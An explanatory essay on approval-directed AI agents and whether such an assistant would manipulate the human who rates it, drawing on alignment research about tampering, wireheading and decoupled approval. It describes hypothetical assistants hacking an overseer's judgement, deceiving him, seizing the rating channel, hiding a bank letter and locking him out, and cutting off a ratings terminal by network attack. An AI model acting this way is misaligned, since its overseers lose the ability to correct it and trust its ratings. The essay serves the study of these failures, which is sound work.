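# Protecting a human overseer from manipulation by an AI that predicts their approval

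## What is an assistant that acts on predicted approval, and what counts as manipulating its overseer?

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that chooses each action by predicting how highly a particular human would rate it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the design in 2014 as an alternative to machines that pursue goals of their own. It shares a weakness with other methods that steer AI systems by human judgement, because the system may be able to influence the person whose ratings it depends on. Researchers disagree about when such a system has an incentive to do so and what would prevent it.

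In the version of *Approval directed agents* on Arbital, a website for explanatory essays, Christiano imagines a human overseer called Hugh and an AI assistant called Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating, from 0 to 1, that Hugh would give each possible action "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The part of Arthur that makes the estimates is the predictor.

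Suppose Arthur manages Hugh's household budget, and £400 is left at the end of the month. The predictor gives a 70% chance that Hugh, after an evening with his bank statements, would rate paying down the credit card at 0.9, and a 30% chance that he would rate it at 0.4 because he expects a car repair. The expected rating is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. Moving the money into savings would get 0.7 for certain, so Arthur pays down the card. The rating is hypothetical, and Hugh never actually spends that evening with his statements. This makes the design attractive, because one person can oversee many such assistants.

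Later writers have not always kept the hypothetical part. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, defines the agent as one that maximises the score an overseer gives it after it has acted. Oesterheld also notes that Christiano gave no formal definition in 2014, but thought it crucial that the overseer look only at the action, not its consequences. On that reading, Hugh judges the card payment by what he and Arthur know today, whether or not the car breaks down in March.

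Arthur's choices also depend on how Hugh assigns ratings. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he assumes that Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is actually best and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. The same problem arises with a budget, since cancelling the home insurance is the better choice in every year without a fire. Christiano suggests that Hugh reserve high ratings for actions that were best given what Arthur knew, and punish disasters far more heavily than excess caution.

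### How this differs from pursuing a goal

An agent whose goal is the largest possible savings balance by December would search for any series of steps that achieves it, including ones Hugh would hate, such as cancelling his dental treatment. In machine learning, such a goal usually takes the form of a reward, a number that the system receives as it acts and whose total it learns to make as large as possible. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers want done, from the observed reward, the number the agent actually receives.

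AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the idealised extreme of a reward maximiser. It weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simple ones more weight, and plans for the highest expected total reward (Hutter, 2012, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*). No real computer can run it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who acts on the game from outside and does not expect anything in it to change the player.

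AIXI plans far ahead, whereas myopic, or one-step, optimisation counts only the reward for the next action. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, express the difference with a discount factor γ. An ordinary agent maximises r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, while a myopic agent sets γ to 0 and maximises only r₁. Christiano's rule is myopic because Arthur picks the action with the best rating now. Arthur can still put money into Hugh's pension, because Hugh, who cares about his old age, supplies the foresight by rating the contribution highly.

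Acting on predicted approval limits performance. If Arthur played chess, he would choose the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which are not always the good ones. Christiano concedes that the quality of Arthur's decisions is limited by whichever of the two is less able. But he argues that the hypothetical Hugh can be much more able than the real one, with days to think, powerful computers and a staff of assistants, and that Hugh can rate small internal steps as well as final choices.

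Christiano accepted a ceiling mainly because he worried about lock-in, where a machine with the wrong goal might never correct the mistake by itself. Arthur has very few fixed commitments. If Hugh loses his job, the predicted ratings change and so does the advice. If Hugh would approve of repairs to Arthur's own design, Arthur makes them. Christiano also expected milder failures. If Hugh is apathetic and skims every proposal, he gets a slack budget rather than the determined pursuit of a distorted version of his wishes, and he will probably notice. This argument is based on the structure of the rule, not on a test, and it assumes that Hugh does not approve of actions that conceal the problem.

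People can also improve the standard itself. Designers can start with a simple Arthur and an ordinary Hugh and strengthen both together, with each Arthur helping to oversee its successor. *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano's follow-up on Arbital, adds that judging an action requires far less of a person than judging a whole future. If an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond, Hugh only has to work out which box is the better bet given everything the AI knows. He doesn't have to find out where the diamond is.

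Christiano left open one difficulty, which he thought was probably the most important. Arthur may run calculations because they help it predict Hugh, and predicting Hugh is then already a small goal. Christiano proposed choosing the internal steps by approval too, so that Arthur runs a calculation because Hugh would approve of running it. This has to stop at some depth, since checking for approval is itself a computation, and below that depth the program follows its instructions.

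### Three ways to supply the predictor

Christiano considers three possible sources for the predicted rating. In the easiest case, Arthur has a question-answering system that can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. For each action, Arthur asks it how Hugh would rate the action from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Replacing "Hugh" in the question with "Hugh after a talk with a debt adviser" is then enough to change the overseer.

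At the other extreme, the system handles only exact mathematical statements, such as the claim that a given algorithm returns a given output. The designers must then define Hugh's considered approval as a computation. Christiano had sketched such definitions but was hesitant about them. An imagined Hugh who reflects for a very long time under idealised conditions may also stop caring about the real world or decide that he lives in a simulation. He stays close to the real Hugh if he reflects for only a few hours at a desk under normal conditions.

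The remaining method is learning from rated examples. Arthur uses an algorithm that predicts the rating of a new action from actions already rated, without a shared language or a definition. At each time step T, Arthur takes the action *a* with the highest expected value of approval_T(*a*) and records its next sensor readings. Hugh may at any time rate any action at any step, including actions Arthur never took. On Sunday he might give 0.2 to Tuesday's takeaway and 0.8 to the home-cooked meal that did not happen. Arthur then updates its model.

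Learning from examples is the most exposed of the three methods, because it defines approval only by the entries in the ratings file. The question in ordinary language refers to Hugh's considered answer, and a mathematical definition refers to the output of a computation, so typing a false number into the file changes neither. With learning from examples, Arthur is trying to predict that false number. Christiano writes that a clever enough Arthur eventually learns that the quantity refers to whatever Hugh will later input. An entry that Hugh makes while drunk, or under a misunderstanding, counts as much as one he makes after an evening with the accounts. So does an entry that someone else makes at his keyboard, a risk Christiano lists. He held that Arthur would still make no effort to manipulate the entries, which others dispute. He would not have used this version where the stakes were high.

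It is also the version engineers know how to build. Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a learner that usually just acts, but with a small probability submits a description of its action to a human operator for a score. It trains to maximise the score it would get under review. Chatbot training is similar. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers fine-tune language models on human feedback to maximise a person's approval of their output.

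### Four ways a rating can go wrong

Suppose Arthur recommends locking Hugh's savings into a five-year bond, and the recorded rating is 0.95. The advice should be rated 0.3, because Hugh will need the money next year for a new roof. The 0.95 could have come about in very different ways.

Hugh may have made a mistake that nobody encouraged, such as forgetting the roof or misreading the penalty for early withdrawal. In that case his judgement is sound, and a reminder would correct his rating. Some researchers model this by treating his sound judgement as a hidden quantity and his actual answers as imperfect evidence of it.

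Arthur may instead have deceived Hugh about the facts, for instance by leaving the penalty out of its summary, so that Hugh reasoned well from false information. True statements can also deceive. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep a traveller off a plane and talks about real recent crashes. Deception can also happen without a plan. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, recall a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that it appeared to have grasped the object.

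A change in Hugh's values or reasoning is harder to repair. Suppose Arthur sends him alarming charts about inflation for months, until Hugh regards any money he can easily access as wasted and no longer cares about the roof. He now knows every fact about the bond and sincerely gives it 0.95, so reminding him of the penalty doesn't change his rating. His views before and after the charts conflict, and someone must decide which to use as the standard. The earlier views aren't automatically the right choice because, as Carroll and colleagues observe, people also change without manipulation, often for the better. Some researchers therefore compare a person with an estimate of how they would have changed without the system. That estimate depends on what would have taken the system's place, which might be a different adviser, a spreadsheet, or nothing.

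In the last case, Arthur has seized the rating channel, either by writing 0.95 into the file or by threatening to withhold the rent payment until Hugh types it. Hugh's beliefs and values are intact, and he privately thinks the bond deserves 0.3. In his concrete proposal, Christiano calls deception recoverable because a second assistant might expose it in time, whereas a threat to the user or an attack on the user's hardware may produce the approval before anyone can object.

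Two technical terms, tampering and wireheading, each describe part of this problem. Tampering means corrupting the feedback an AI learns from, through either the person who gives it or the machinery that carries it. Wireheading means getting a high score by taking control of whatever produces the score, instead of doing what the score was meant to measure. The word goes back to 1950s experiments in which rats compulsively stimulated their brains' pleasure centres through electrodes. Africa and Ting treat wireheading as one kind of reward hacking, their wider term for exploiting a flawed measure. They distinguish it from other kinds because preventing it requires a design in which the agent cannot reach the measuring apparatus, rather than a better measure. They count the gripper as ordinary reward hacking, although it worked by spoiling the rater's view, which suggests that the two can be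 hard to tell apart.

### Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

An assistant can change its overseer's rating without manipulating him. If Arthur shows Hugh the interest rate on his credit card and how much he would save by paying it off, and Hugh's rating for paying it off rises from 0.5 to 0.8, Arthur has done its job. Manipulation means changing what the overseer believes, values or says in a way that bypasses his sound judgement, with brainwashing as the extreme.

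Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by how each influences people. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, is open about its aims, and succeeds only if the case holds up under the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, and it wrongs the person even when the outcome is harmless. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly contrasts reasons that a person can consciously evaluate with influence that often works covertly.

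Carroll and colleagues put more weight on covertness. They argue that influence a person knows about is persuasion if the person meaningfully assents to it and coercion if not. They admit that nobody has a general answer to how much the person must know. For example, Hugh may know that Arthur is trying to get him to save more, but not why its messages arrive on the evening before payday.

Other cases are hard to classify under any definition. Graphic pictures on cigarette packets give smokers no new information, but few people would call them manipulation. Making organ donation the default greatly raises registration by relying on inertia, and people disagree about whether the benign effect excuses the method. Some authors avoid the question of harm by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this would include a tutoring program that orders its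 exercises so that pupils learn more. It would also include a budget adviser. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses persuasion that some would call neutral or beneficial alongside harmful manipulation, because the two are hard to separate.

Measuring an AI's influence on people does not settle what counts as manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the financial task, participants divided a hypothetical sum, $1,000 for the Americans, between a steady fund and a risky one. They then either read cards slanted towards one fund or chatted with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had covert instructions to promote one. Some participants chatted with a version told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. Others chatted with a version that had the same kind of covert goal but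 was told not to deceive. Both versions reversed people's preferences more often than the cards did, with no significant difference between them, although the manipulative version did more to strengthen views people already held.

In the studies on public policy, the researchers also counted manipulative cues. These appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version told to use them and 8.8% of replies from the other, yet the two versions were about equally effective at influencing people. The comparison is imperfect because the milder version also had a hidden aim and sometimes used the same tactics. Still, the size of a change in Hugh's rating would be poor evidence of how Arthur caused it.

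## Would such an assistant have a reason to manipulate the person?

Christiano thought such an assistant would have no reason to manipulate the person. He wrote on Arbital that even a version of Arthur that learns from rated examples "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments". One reader thought this was too strong and argued with him in the comments. Christiano maintained that his description was basically fair but allowed that he might be misunderstanding the objection or be wrong.

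The reader objected that this Arthur looks like AIXI with a time horizon of one step. Such an agent ignores schemes that would raise its reward only next year, but it carries out any that would raise it immediately. Suppose reading a certain argument would "mindhack" Hugh, giving him alien values and a very high opinion of Arthur. If Hugh is about to enter the next rating, a one-step reward maximiser shows him the argument. The reader could not see why Arthur would act differently.

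A machine has a reason to cause an event, in one sense, if causing it is what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental goal. This requires that the agent can cause the event and that the event increases the reward it observes. They draw the situation as a causal diagram, in which influencing Hugh can be an instrumental goal only if he lies on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to its reward. For a reward maximiser he does, because the assistant's message affects Hugh and Hugh affects the reward. But Everitt and colleagues caution that such diagrams can only rule out an instrumental goal, not establish one, because an arrow means only that one thing may depend on another.

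### Two routes from an action to its rating

Christiano replied that Arthur's choice of action affects the rating he receives in two ways. It determines which action Hugh rates, and it may also change Hugh in ways that alter his ratings. One-step AIXI accounts for both effects, but Arthur accounts only for the first.

The reward maximiser ranks an action *a* by E[approval(*a*) | Arthur does *a*]. This is the rating it expects in a world where *a* has happened, including any effect *a* has had on Hugh. Arthur ranks *a* by E[approval(*a*)], the rating he expects given his present beliefs. Those beliefs include a guess about what he will do, and he keeps this guess fixed as he compares options.

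Christiano illustrated the difference with two actions. Action X causes Hugh to raise all his ratings by 0.2, but Hugh always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. For example, X might be a flattering summary of Hugh's month, which puts him in a generous mood, and Y a plain list of the bills due. Hugh gives X 0.5 and Y 0.6 in his ordinary mood, and 0.7 and 0.8 in his generous mood. The reward maximiser would get 0.7 for sending the summary and 0.6 for sending the list, so it sends the summary. Arthur, who assigns probability *p* to sending the summary, expects ratings of 0.5 + 0.2*p* for X and 0.6 + 0.2*p* for Y. He sends the list because its expected rating is 0.1 higher whatever *p* is.

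The same reasoning applies to any influence that raises all of Hugh's ratings equally, however large the increase. It also applies to an influence that makes Hugh rate every action 1. That would be the best possible outcome for a reward maximiser, but it is no use to Arthur, because no action then has an advantage over another.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) gives a formal method for training an agent to maximise the effect of its actions on the reward only along causal paths that avoid the "delicate state". This term means any part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as users' preferences. An agent trained this way does not intend to change people's preferences, but it may still change them as a side effect because it isn't trying to avoid doing so.

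### A hack that Arthur expects

Hugh's order of preference never changes in the X and Y example, since he likes the list better in either mood. The reader's "mindhack" would change the order. Christiano therefore reduced the problem to two actions, NULL, which does nothing, and HACK, which takes over Hugh's judgement. Four ratings then matter. With illustrative numbers, they might be:

| Who gives the rating | NULL | HACK |
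|---|---|---|
| Hugh as he is | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hugh after the hack | 0.1 | 1.0 |

A reward maximiser uses only two of the four ratings. It gets 0.9 from an unchanged Hugh if it does nothing and 1.0 from a changed Hugh if it hacks him, so it hacks him. It ignores the 0.1 that the unchanged Hugh would give to being hacked. It would refrain only if it could get 1.0 honestly.

Arthur uses all four. Let *p* be the probability he gives to the hack happening. He then expects NULL to score 0.9(1 − *p*) + 0.1*p*, which is 0.9 − 0.8*p*, and HACK to score 0.1(1 − *p*) + 1.0*p*, which is 0.1 + 0.9*p*. HACK has the higher expected score when 1.7*p* > 0.8, or when *p* is greater than 8/17 (about 0.47).

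Christiano also concluded that Arthur hacks if he thinks a hack is likely enough. The formula in Christiano's comment seems to have its weights swapped, since it multiplies the unchanged Hugh's ratings by the probability of a hack. As written, it implies that Arthur hacks only when *p* is below 9/17, the opposite of what Christiano goes on to say.

Oddly, the expectation behind this result is about Arthur's own behaviour. If he is sure that he will not hack, NULL scores 0.9 against 0.1 and he does nothing. If he is sure that he will, HACK scores 1.0 against 0.1 and he hacks. In both cases he does what he expected because he expected it. Hare and Hedden discuss the general pattern in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, where they examine theories on which what you ought to do can depend on what you believe you will do.

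The self-frustrating kind can also arise for Arthur. Suppose Hugh would approve of seeing a grim forecast of his pension, but after seeing it would wish that Arthur had kept quiet. Whether Arthur expects to show the forecast or to stay silent, the predicted ratings favour doing the opposite, so his expectation will be wrong if he follows them.

When Arthur does hack, he takes it as given that Hugh will soon be altered and does what the altered Hugh would like. He is not trying to raise his rating. By Everitt and colleagues' definition, he has no instrumental goal to alter Hugh, because altering Hugh earns no credit in his ranking. Hugh still ends up altered, so a designer who removes the reason for manipulation may not prevent it.

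The threshold depends on how strongly each version of Hugh holds his view. Let *m* be the margin by which the real Hugh prefers NULL, and *n* the margin by which the hacked Hugh prefers HACK. Arthur hacks when *p* is greater than *m*/(*m* + *n*). In the table, *m* is 0.8 and *n* is 0.9. If the real Hugh only mildly minded being hacked, and gave NULL 0.6 and HACK 0.5, the threshold would fall to 0.1. He can raise it the most by giving NULL 1 and HACK 0. The threshold is then at least one half, because *n* cannot be larger than 1.

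Christiano thought that lower-level parts of the agent would have to determine *p*, and he found it hard to know what would actually happen. He noted only that this is qualitatively different from AIXI, which hacks whenever it cannot get the maximum score some other way. More can be said about an agent that engineers train.

### What training does to the expectation

An ordinary learner receives a rating only for the action it has just taken. Whenever it hacks, the rating comes from a hacked Hugh, so it learns that HACK is worth 1.0 and NULL 0.9. It therefore compares the two actions as the reward maximiser does, even if the engineers call the rating "approval" and tell the agent to look only one step ahead. To compare them as Arthur does, the learner also needs ratings of actions it did not take. Christiano said in his reply that the proposal requires Hugh to provide these.

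*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turns this requirement into an algorithm. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same probability distribution. It carries out one, asks its supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating. The action that might corrupt the supervisor is therefore chosen independently of the one being rated.

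They prove that this works if the corruption adds the same amount to every answer, as in the case of X and Y. In the simplest version, each training step multiplies the supervisor's answer by a term that indicates how to make the queried action more likely. That term averages to zero over all the queries the agent might have drawn, so a bonus that doesn't depend on the query leaves the average training step the same as it would be with honest answers. An ordinary learner instead chooses the action with the largest sum of true approval and bonus, so true approval hardly affects its choice if the bonus is large enough.

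Uesato and colleagues say this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, such as HACK, which specifically raise their own ratings. They suspect the protection would still hold if the agent were unlikely enough to choose such an action at any step, but they leave the proof to later work.

The numbers in the table show how unlikely the hack must be at the start for training to make it rarer. Suppose the hack wears off after each rating, and the agent currently chooses HACK with probability *p*. Its questions about NULL then get an average answer of 0.9 − 0.8*p*, and its questions about HACK get 0.1 + 0.9*p*, which are Arthur's two sums again. Training makes the hack rarer if *p* is below 8/17 (about 0.47) and more common if *p* is above it. An untrained agent that picks between the two actions at random starts at 0.5, slightly above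 the threshold, so training makes it hack more. If it also has enough harmless options that Hugh rates like NULL to make nine in total, it starts at 0.1 and training makes it hack less. An ordinary learner moves towards HACK from any starting point at which it tries both actions.

The self-confirming hack can arise from how often the agent happens to try it early in training, even if the agent never reflects on its own character. Engineers could try to keep the hack rare during that period, but they might have to do so without knowing what it looks like.

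Uesato and colleagues also ran an experiment to test how much the one-step horizon achieves by itself. In a simulated 3D world, an avatar collects apples. Small apples are worth 1 each, and a large one worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the avatar stands on a sensor. The world stores each rating the agent receives as the distance between two blocks on the floor, which the avatar can push or throw. A network trained earlier on a version with incorruptible rewards supplied the approval ratings in place of a person. It was not designed to penalize tampering.

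An ordinary far-sighted reward maximiser tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes and earned an average real reward of 1.0. Short-sighted agents that learned from approval of their own actions tampered in 26% or 18% of episodes, depending on the learning algorithm. With decoupled questions, these rates fell to 12% and 6%, and the average real reward rose to 11.9 and 13.7. For comparison, an agent that learned directly from the true rewards had nothing to gain from the blocks, but still disturbed them in 6% of episodes and earned an average of 14.8.

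The short-sighted agents support the reader's side of the argument as well as Christiano's. They gathered apples as intended and never went out of their way to find a block, but when they happened to come across one, they threw it to get a higher rating and then went back to the apples. A horizon of one step removed the incentive to create opportunities for tampering, but not the incentive to use those that came up. The decoupled agents mostly ignored the blocks. It is unclear whether these results carry over to people, because an argument can change what a person values, and the blocks had no values to change.

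### Ratings entered later, or by someone else

All of this assumes that Hugh gives his rating promptly, but an Arthur who learns from examples may have to predict ratings that arrive much later. In the worst case, described in one reply in the discussion, Arthur predicts that a later Arthur will escape control and then enter high ratings for the actions that made the escape possible. Arthur takes those actions now because he predicts they will be rated highly, which makes the prediction come true.

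Arthur can still end up carrying out a long plan, even though he considers only the rating for today's action. Suppose he hides a letter from the bank on Monday, changes the recovery address on Hugh's account on Wednesday, and locks Hugh out on Friday. On Saturday he enters a rating of 1.0 for everything he did that week. On Monday, hiding the letter already has an expected rating close to the probability that the rest of the week goes according to plan. No single step needs to be a hack, and Arthur needs to care about Saturday only because Monday's action is rated then.

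The obvious solution is to finalize each rating before the next step happens. Oesterheld recommends something similar for a different purpose. He argues that if designers want the overseer's way of weighing decisions to govern the agent, the overseer must assign the score before making new observations of the world. This makes the score less accurate and may slow learning, since Hugh can't wait to see whether the investment did well.

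Farquhar and colleagues impose the same restriction on their method, which combines one-step optimisation with ratings from a far-sighted overseer. The overseer may predict an action's consequences but may not look at them. Under that condition, they prove that the agent has no incentive to control any later state of the world or any later reward. When they let approval depend on outcomes, multi-step schemes could return, even though the agent still optimised only one step at a time. Under the theorem, the agent still has an incentive to control the present rating, for instance by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well.

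Christiano came to think that the main remaining danger was from outsiders, who might displace Hugh and then approve of whatever had helped them do it. Suppose a fraudster wants Arthur to hand over Hugh's password. Hugh would rate that 0 and paying the gas bill 0.8. The fraudster, once in control of the file, would rate handing over the password 1 and everything else 0. If Arthur thinks there is a probability *q* that the fraudster's ratings will be the ones that count, his expected rating is *q* for handing over the password and 0.8(1 − *q*) for paying the bill, so he hands over the password once *q* passes 4/9.

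An outsider is worse than a hack that Arthur stumbles on, because the outsider can influence what Arthur expects. A fraudster can raise *q* without touching the ratings file by convincing Arthur that the takeover is coming and that early helpers will get full marks. Arthur's indifference to changing Hugh offers no protection against this. Ordinary security helps, such as control over who can enter ratings, together with a deadline after which nobody can revise them.

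Arthur may also manipulate Hugh because Hugh wants him to, which Christiano gave as the most obvious exception to his claim. Hugh might ask Arthur to hide the true balance of his savings account so that Hugh isn't tempted to spend it, and to lie about the balance if Hugh asks. Deceiving Hugh is then the action he rates most highly when nobody interferes. Whether this wrongs him is debatable, but it isn't a failure of the rule.

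### One step that hides a long plan

The reader also objected that what counts as "one step" depends on Arthur's model of the world. Arthur could take an action that immediately cuts his connection to the ratings terminal through a network attack, spend as long as he needs getting access to the terminal, and then give the action full marks. The whole campaign might last weeks, but the ratings file may record it as a single action with a rating of 1, because no other rating could arrive in between.

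Christiano's answer was to make each action too small to contain a plan for seizing control. If Arthur can only send one sentence or pay one bill before Hugh's next chance to rate him, most plans for a takeover would not fit into a single action. Elsewhere in the discussion, he said that even each bit sent to a machine's motors could count as an action. He admitted that using approval to choose whole plans would bring the problem back, but thought it would then be easier to handle because people can watch a plan unfold and intervene.

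Keeping actions small and rating them promptly work only in combination. Hiding the letter, changing the address and locking Hugh out were already separate steps, and splitting them further would not have helped, because all the ratings came in on Saturday. If Hugh rates Monday's step on Monday, that step can gain from a corrupted rating only if it corrupts the rating by itself that same day.

The defence makes Hugh's job harder. Another commenter objected that people don't approve of actions in themselves. If a robot asks to move its foot a little to the left, Hugh can think about it for hours and still have no opinion, even if the movement will help release a virus. Christiano agreed that Hugh must reason about how well an action serves his goals, and that Arthur must predict the result of that reasoning. This is manageable when the action is paying a bill, but much harder when it is one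 bit of a motor command, because the rating would depend almost entirely on what Hugh expects to follow.

Uesato and colleagues expect that real systems trained on approval would choose among high-level actions, such as instructions to a lower-level controller, because supervisors find those more natural to judge. They point out that one such action, in an otherwise good course of behaviour, could set off a long series of smaller ones that tamper with the feedback. This was one of their arguments for decoupling, since an agent's short-sightedness offers little protection when a single action can be that powerful.

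One small step can be enough to manipulate a person. A six-word message telling Hugh that his bank has failed, for example, could change every rating he gives that afternoon. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step reward hacking, in which one undesired action gets a high reward, from the kind that needs at least two steps combined. Their example of the single-step kind is a chatbot that tells a user what the user already believes, and they say their method cannot fix this.

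### How much of the claim survives

After working through NULL and HACK, Christiano said he thought the protection came mainly from having a small enough set of actions and from defining approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action did not happen. The two routes were not a major part of it. The second measure removes *p* from the table. NULL gets 0.9 and HACK gets 0.1 whatever Arthur expects to do, because a Hugh who has not been hacked gives both ratings. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* similarly describes approval-direction as using the current human to evaluate plans. Either version would answer the "mindhack" objection in this simple form, provided that someone can obtain the rating.

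The reader is therefore right that the original sentence is too strong. It holds without qualification only for influences that don't change the order of Hugh's preferences. When an influence would change that order, Arthur may manipulate Hugh if he expects to, if an outsider gives him grounds to, or if one of his actions is large enough to include the whole manipulation. The essay partly acknowledges this in its next lines, which say that the prediction depends on Arthur's predictions about himself.

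Christiano was still right that Arthur differs from a one-step reward maximiser, a difference the reader's comparison with short-sighted AIXI missed. With the ratings in the table, the reward maximiser hacks Hugh every time it can. If Arthur starts out expecting to behave, he continues to behave, and the more strongly Hugh objects to being hacked, the harder it is to get Arthur to start hacking him. But this advantage depends on a design in which Hugh also rates actions that Arthur did not take. A chatbot trained in the usual way is scored by someone who has just read its reply, so the score already reflects any effect the reply has had on them.

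## Does letting the present human judge each plan remove the reason?

If the present Hugh judges every plan before Arthur acts, a plan to change Hugh's mind needs his approval before it can change him. This removes one reason for manipulation, since Arthur gains nothing from a brainwashed Hugh's approval. Arthur can still have other reasons to manipulate Hugh, and the protection depends on how well Hugh judges the plans. The idea extends an older remedy for a simpler problem, in which a machine interferes with its own scoring.

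### A machine that alters its scoring box

Suppose Arthur has a scoring box, a small program that awards one point for each pound of Hugh's debt that gets paid off. Arthur can either pay £400 off Hugh's credit card or rewrite the box to print 1,000,000. If he ranks plans by predicting what the box will print, he will rewrite the box, because he expects that to score 1,000,000 and paying the card to score only 400.

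Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, calls this the easy problem of wireheading in *The Pointers Problem*. Arthur can solve it by applying the present box to each future he imagines. In the future where he has rewritten the box, Hugh has paid off no debt, so the present box gives that future 0 points, while paying the card still gets 400.

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) argued that reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this goal does not match human goals. Dewey proposed instead an observation-utility agent, which applies its own measure of value directly to the course of events it expects. Dewey credited the idea to Nick Hay, who described it in 2005.

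The remedy depends on the difference between using a judgement and predicting a later report of it. Someone who asks "Would this be kind?" is using their judgement, but if they ask "Will I say afterwards that it was kind?" they are predicting a report, and they could also make the answer yes by becoming a worse judge of kindness.

Everitt and colleagues express the difference in symbols. Let Sₜ be the state of the world at step t, and Θₜ the scoring rule in force at that step. An ordinary agent deciding at step k adds up R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over the future, so a change to the rule changes the total. The redesigned agent adds up R(Sₜ; Θₖ), so it scores every future state by the rule in force at step k.

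This leaves open how the agent should treat later changes to the rule. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the options with a grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial rule rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the rule, and the agent can also alter it by standing on certain tiles. An ordinary reward maximiser sets the rule to reward both and collects everything. An agent that scores futures by its present rule, and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. A third kind of agent plans as if its present rule will govern all its later actions, even though this is false. It has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles, and ends up gathering diamonds.

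### When the box is a person

In what Demski calls the hard problem of wireheading, a person takes the place of the box. Arthur now has to satisfy Hugh, and he can do so by making Hugh easier to satisfy. Making Arthur uncertain about what Hugh values doesn't solve this. If Arthur is unsure whether Hugh wants to retire early or take a cheap holiday, he has a motive to talk Hugh into wanting the holiday, because it is easier to provide. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) worked out when agents that learn their values face this problem.

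Demski (2018) treats approval-directed agents as a second use of the remedy for the scoring box in *Stable Pointers to Value II*. Arthur now submits the plan "brainwash Hugh" to the present Hugh instead of predicting what a future Hugh will say. As with the hack in the last section, the plan gets a low rating.

The argument has four premises:

- Arthur carries out a plan only if the present Hugh, or a model of him inside Arthur, rates it highly.
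- The present Hugh gives low ratings to plans that manipulate him.
- If a model does the rating, it gives the same answer as Hugh.
- Hugh understands the plan well enough to recognise the manipulation in it.

If all four hold, Arthur does not carry out plans to manipulate Hugh.

Protecting Hugh this way depends on his dislike of manipulation. The box needed no rule against tampering, because rewriting it pays off no debt and so earns no points. But Everitt and colleagues get their result only by assuming that the scoring rule is private to the agent, meaning that it cannot directly affect the rest of the world. Hugh does affect the rest of the world, because he spends his own money. Suppose he wants to have £5,000 by Christmas, and Arthur expects him to spend it on presents in early December. Making him anxious about money would then be an effective way to achieve what the present Hugh wants.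 Arthur will refrain only if the present Hugh objects to the anxiety more than he wants the £5,000.

Judging each plan by the present person's preferences can still give an AI a reason to change that person, because sometimes the person wants the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he does nothing about it. His assistant could motivate him, but once he is a poet he will hate it. An assistant that judges everything by Derek's original preferences turns him into a poet and keeps him one, although the later Derek rates every further step at −10.

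### How the copy of Hugh can go wrong

Hugh cannot personally inspect every plan. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, returned to Demski's argument in March 2026 in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, pointing out that one person going about their day considers several plans a second, or millions a year. Useful amounts of AI labour would probably need billions or trillions of evaluations, and the AI would form its plans in terms of a world model that people cannot read. A learned copy of Hugh would therefore have to judge the plans, and both Demski and Byrnes ask how anyone could trust that copy.

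Even a rare error matters if Arthur searches widely. Suppose the copy is right about all but 1 plan in 10,000, and gives each exception a perfect 1 although Hugh would hate it. If Arthur considers 20 plans, there is about a 0.2% chance that they include an exception. If he considers 100,000, he should expect about ten, and since he picks the plan with the highest rating, he will probably carry one out. The errors are also likely to be concentrated among strange plans, such as new ways of manipulating someone, because Hugh has never rated anything like them.

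More examples would help with some of these errors, but Demski describes one that they cannot correct. A system that learns what "building a bridge" means from examples people have labelled could learn the intended meaning or "whatever people labelled as building a bridge in this set of examples". The literal reading fits the data at least as well as the intended one, and better wherever someone made a mistake. Engineers cannot rule out the literal reading by adding examples, because it fits whatever label people give each new one.

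A copy of Hugh trained on a ratings file has the same weakness. If the copy learns to predict the file, including its false entries, Arthur is again predicting a report, even though the designers used the copy in place of Hugh's present judgement.

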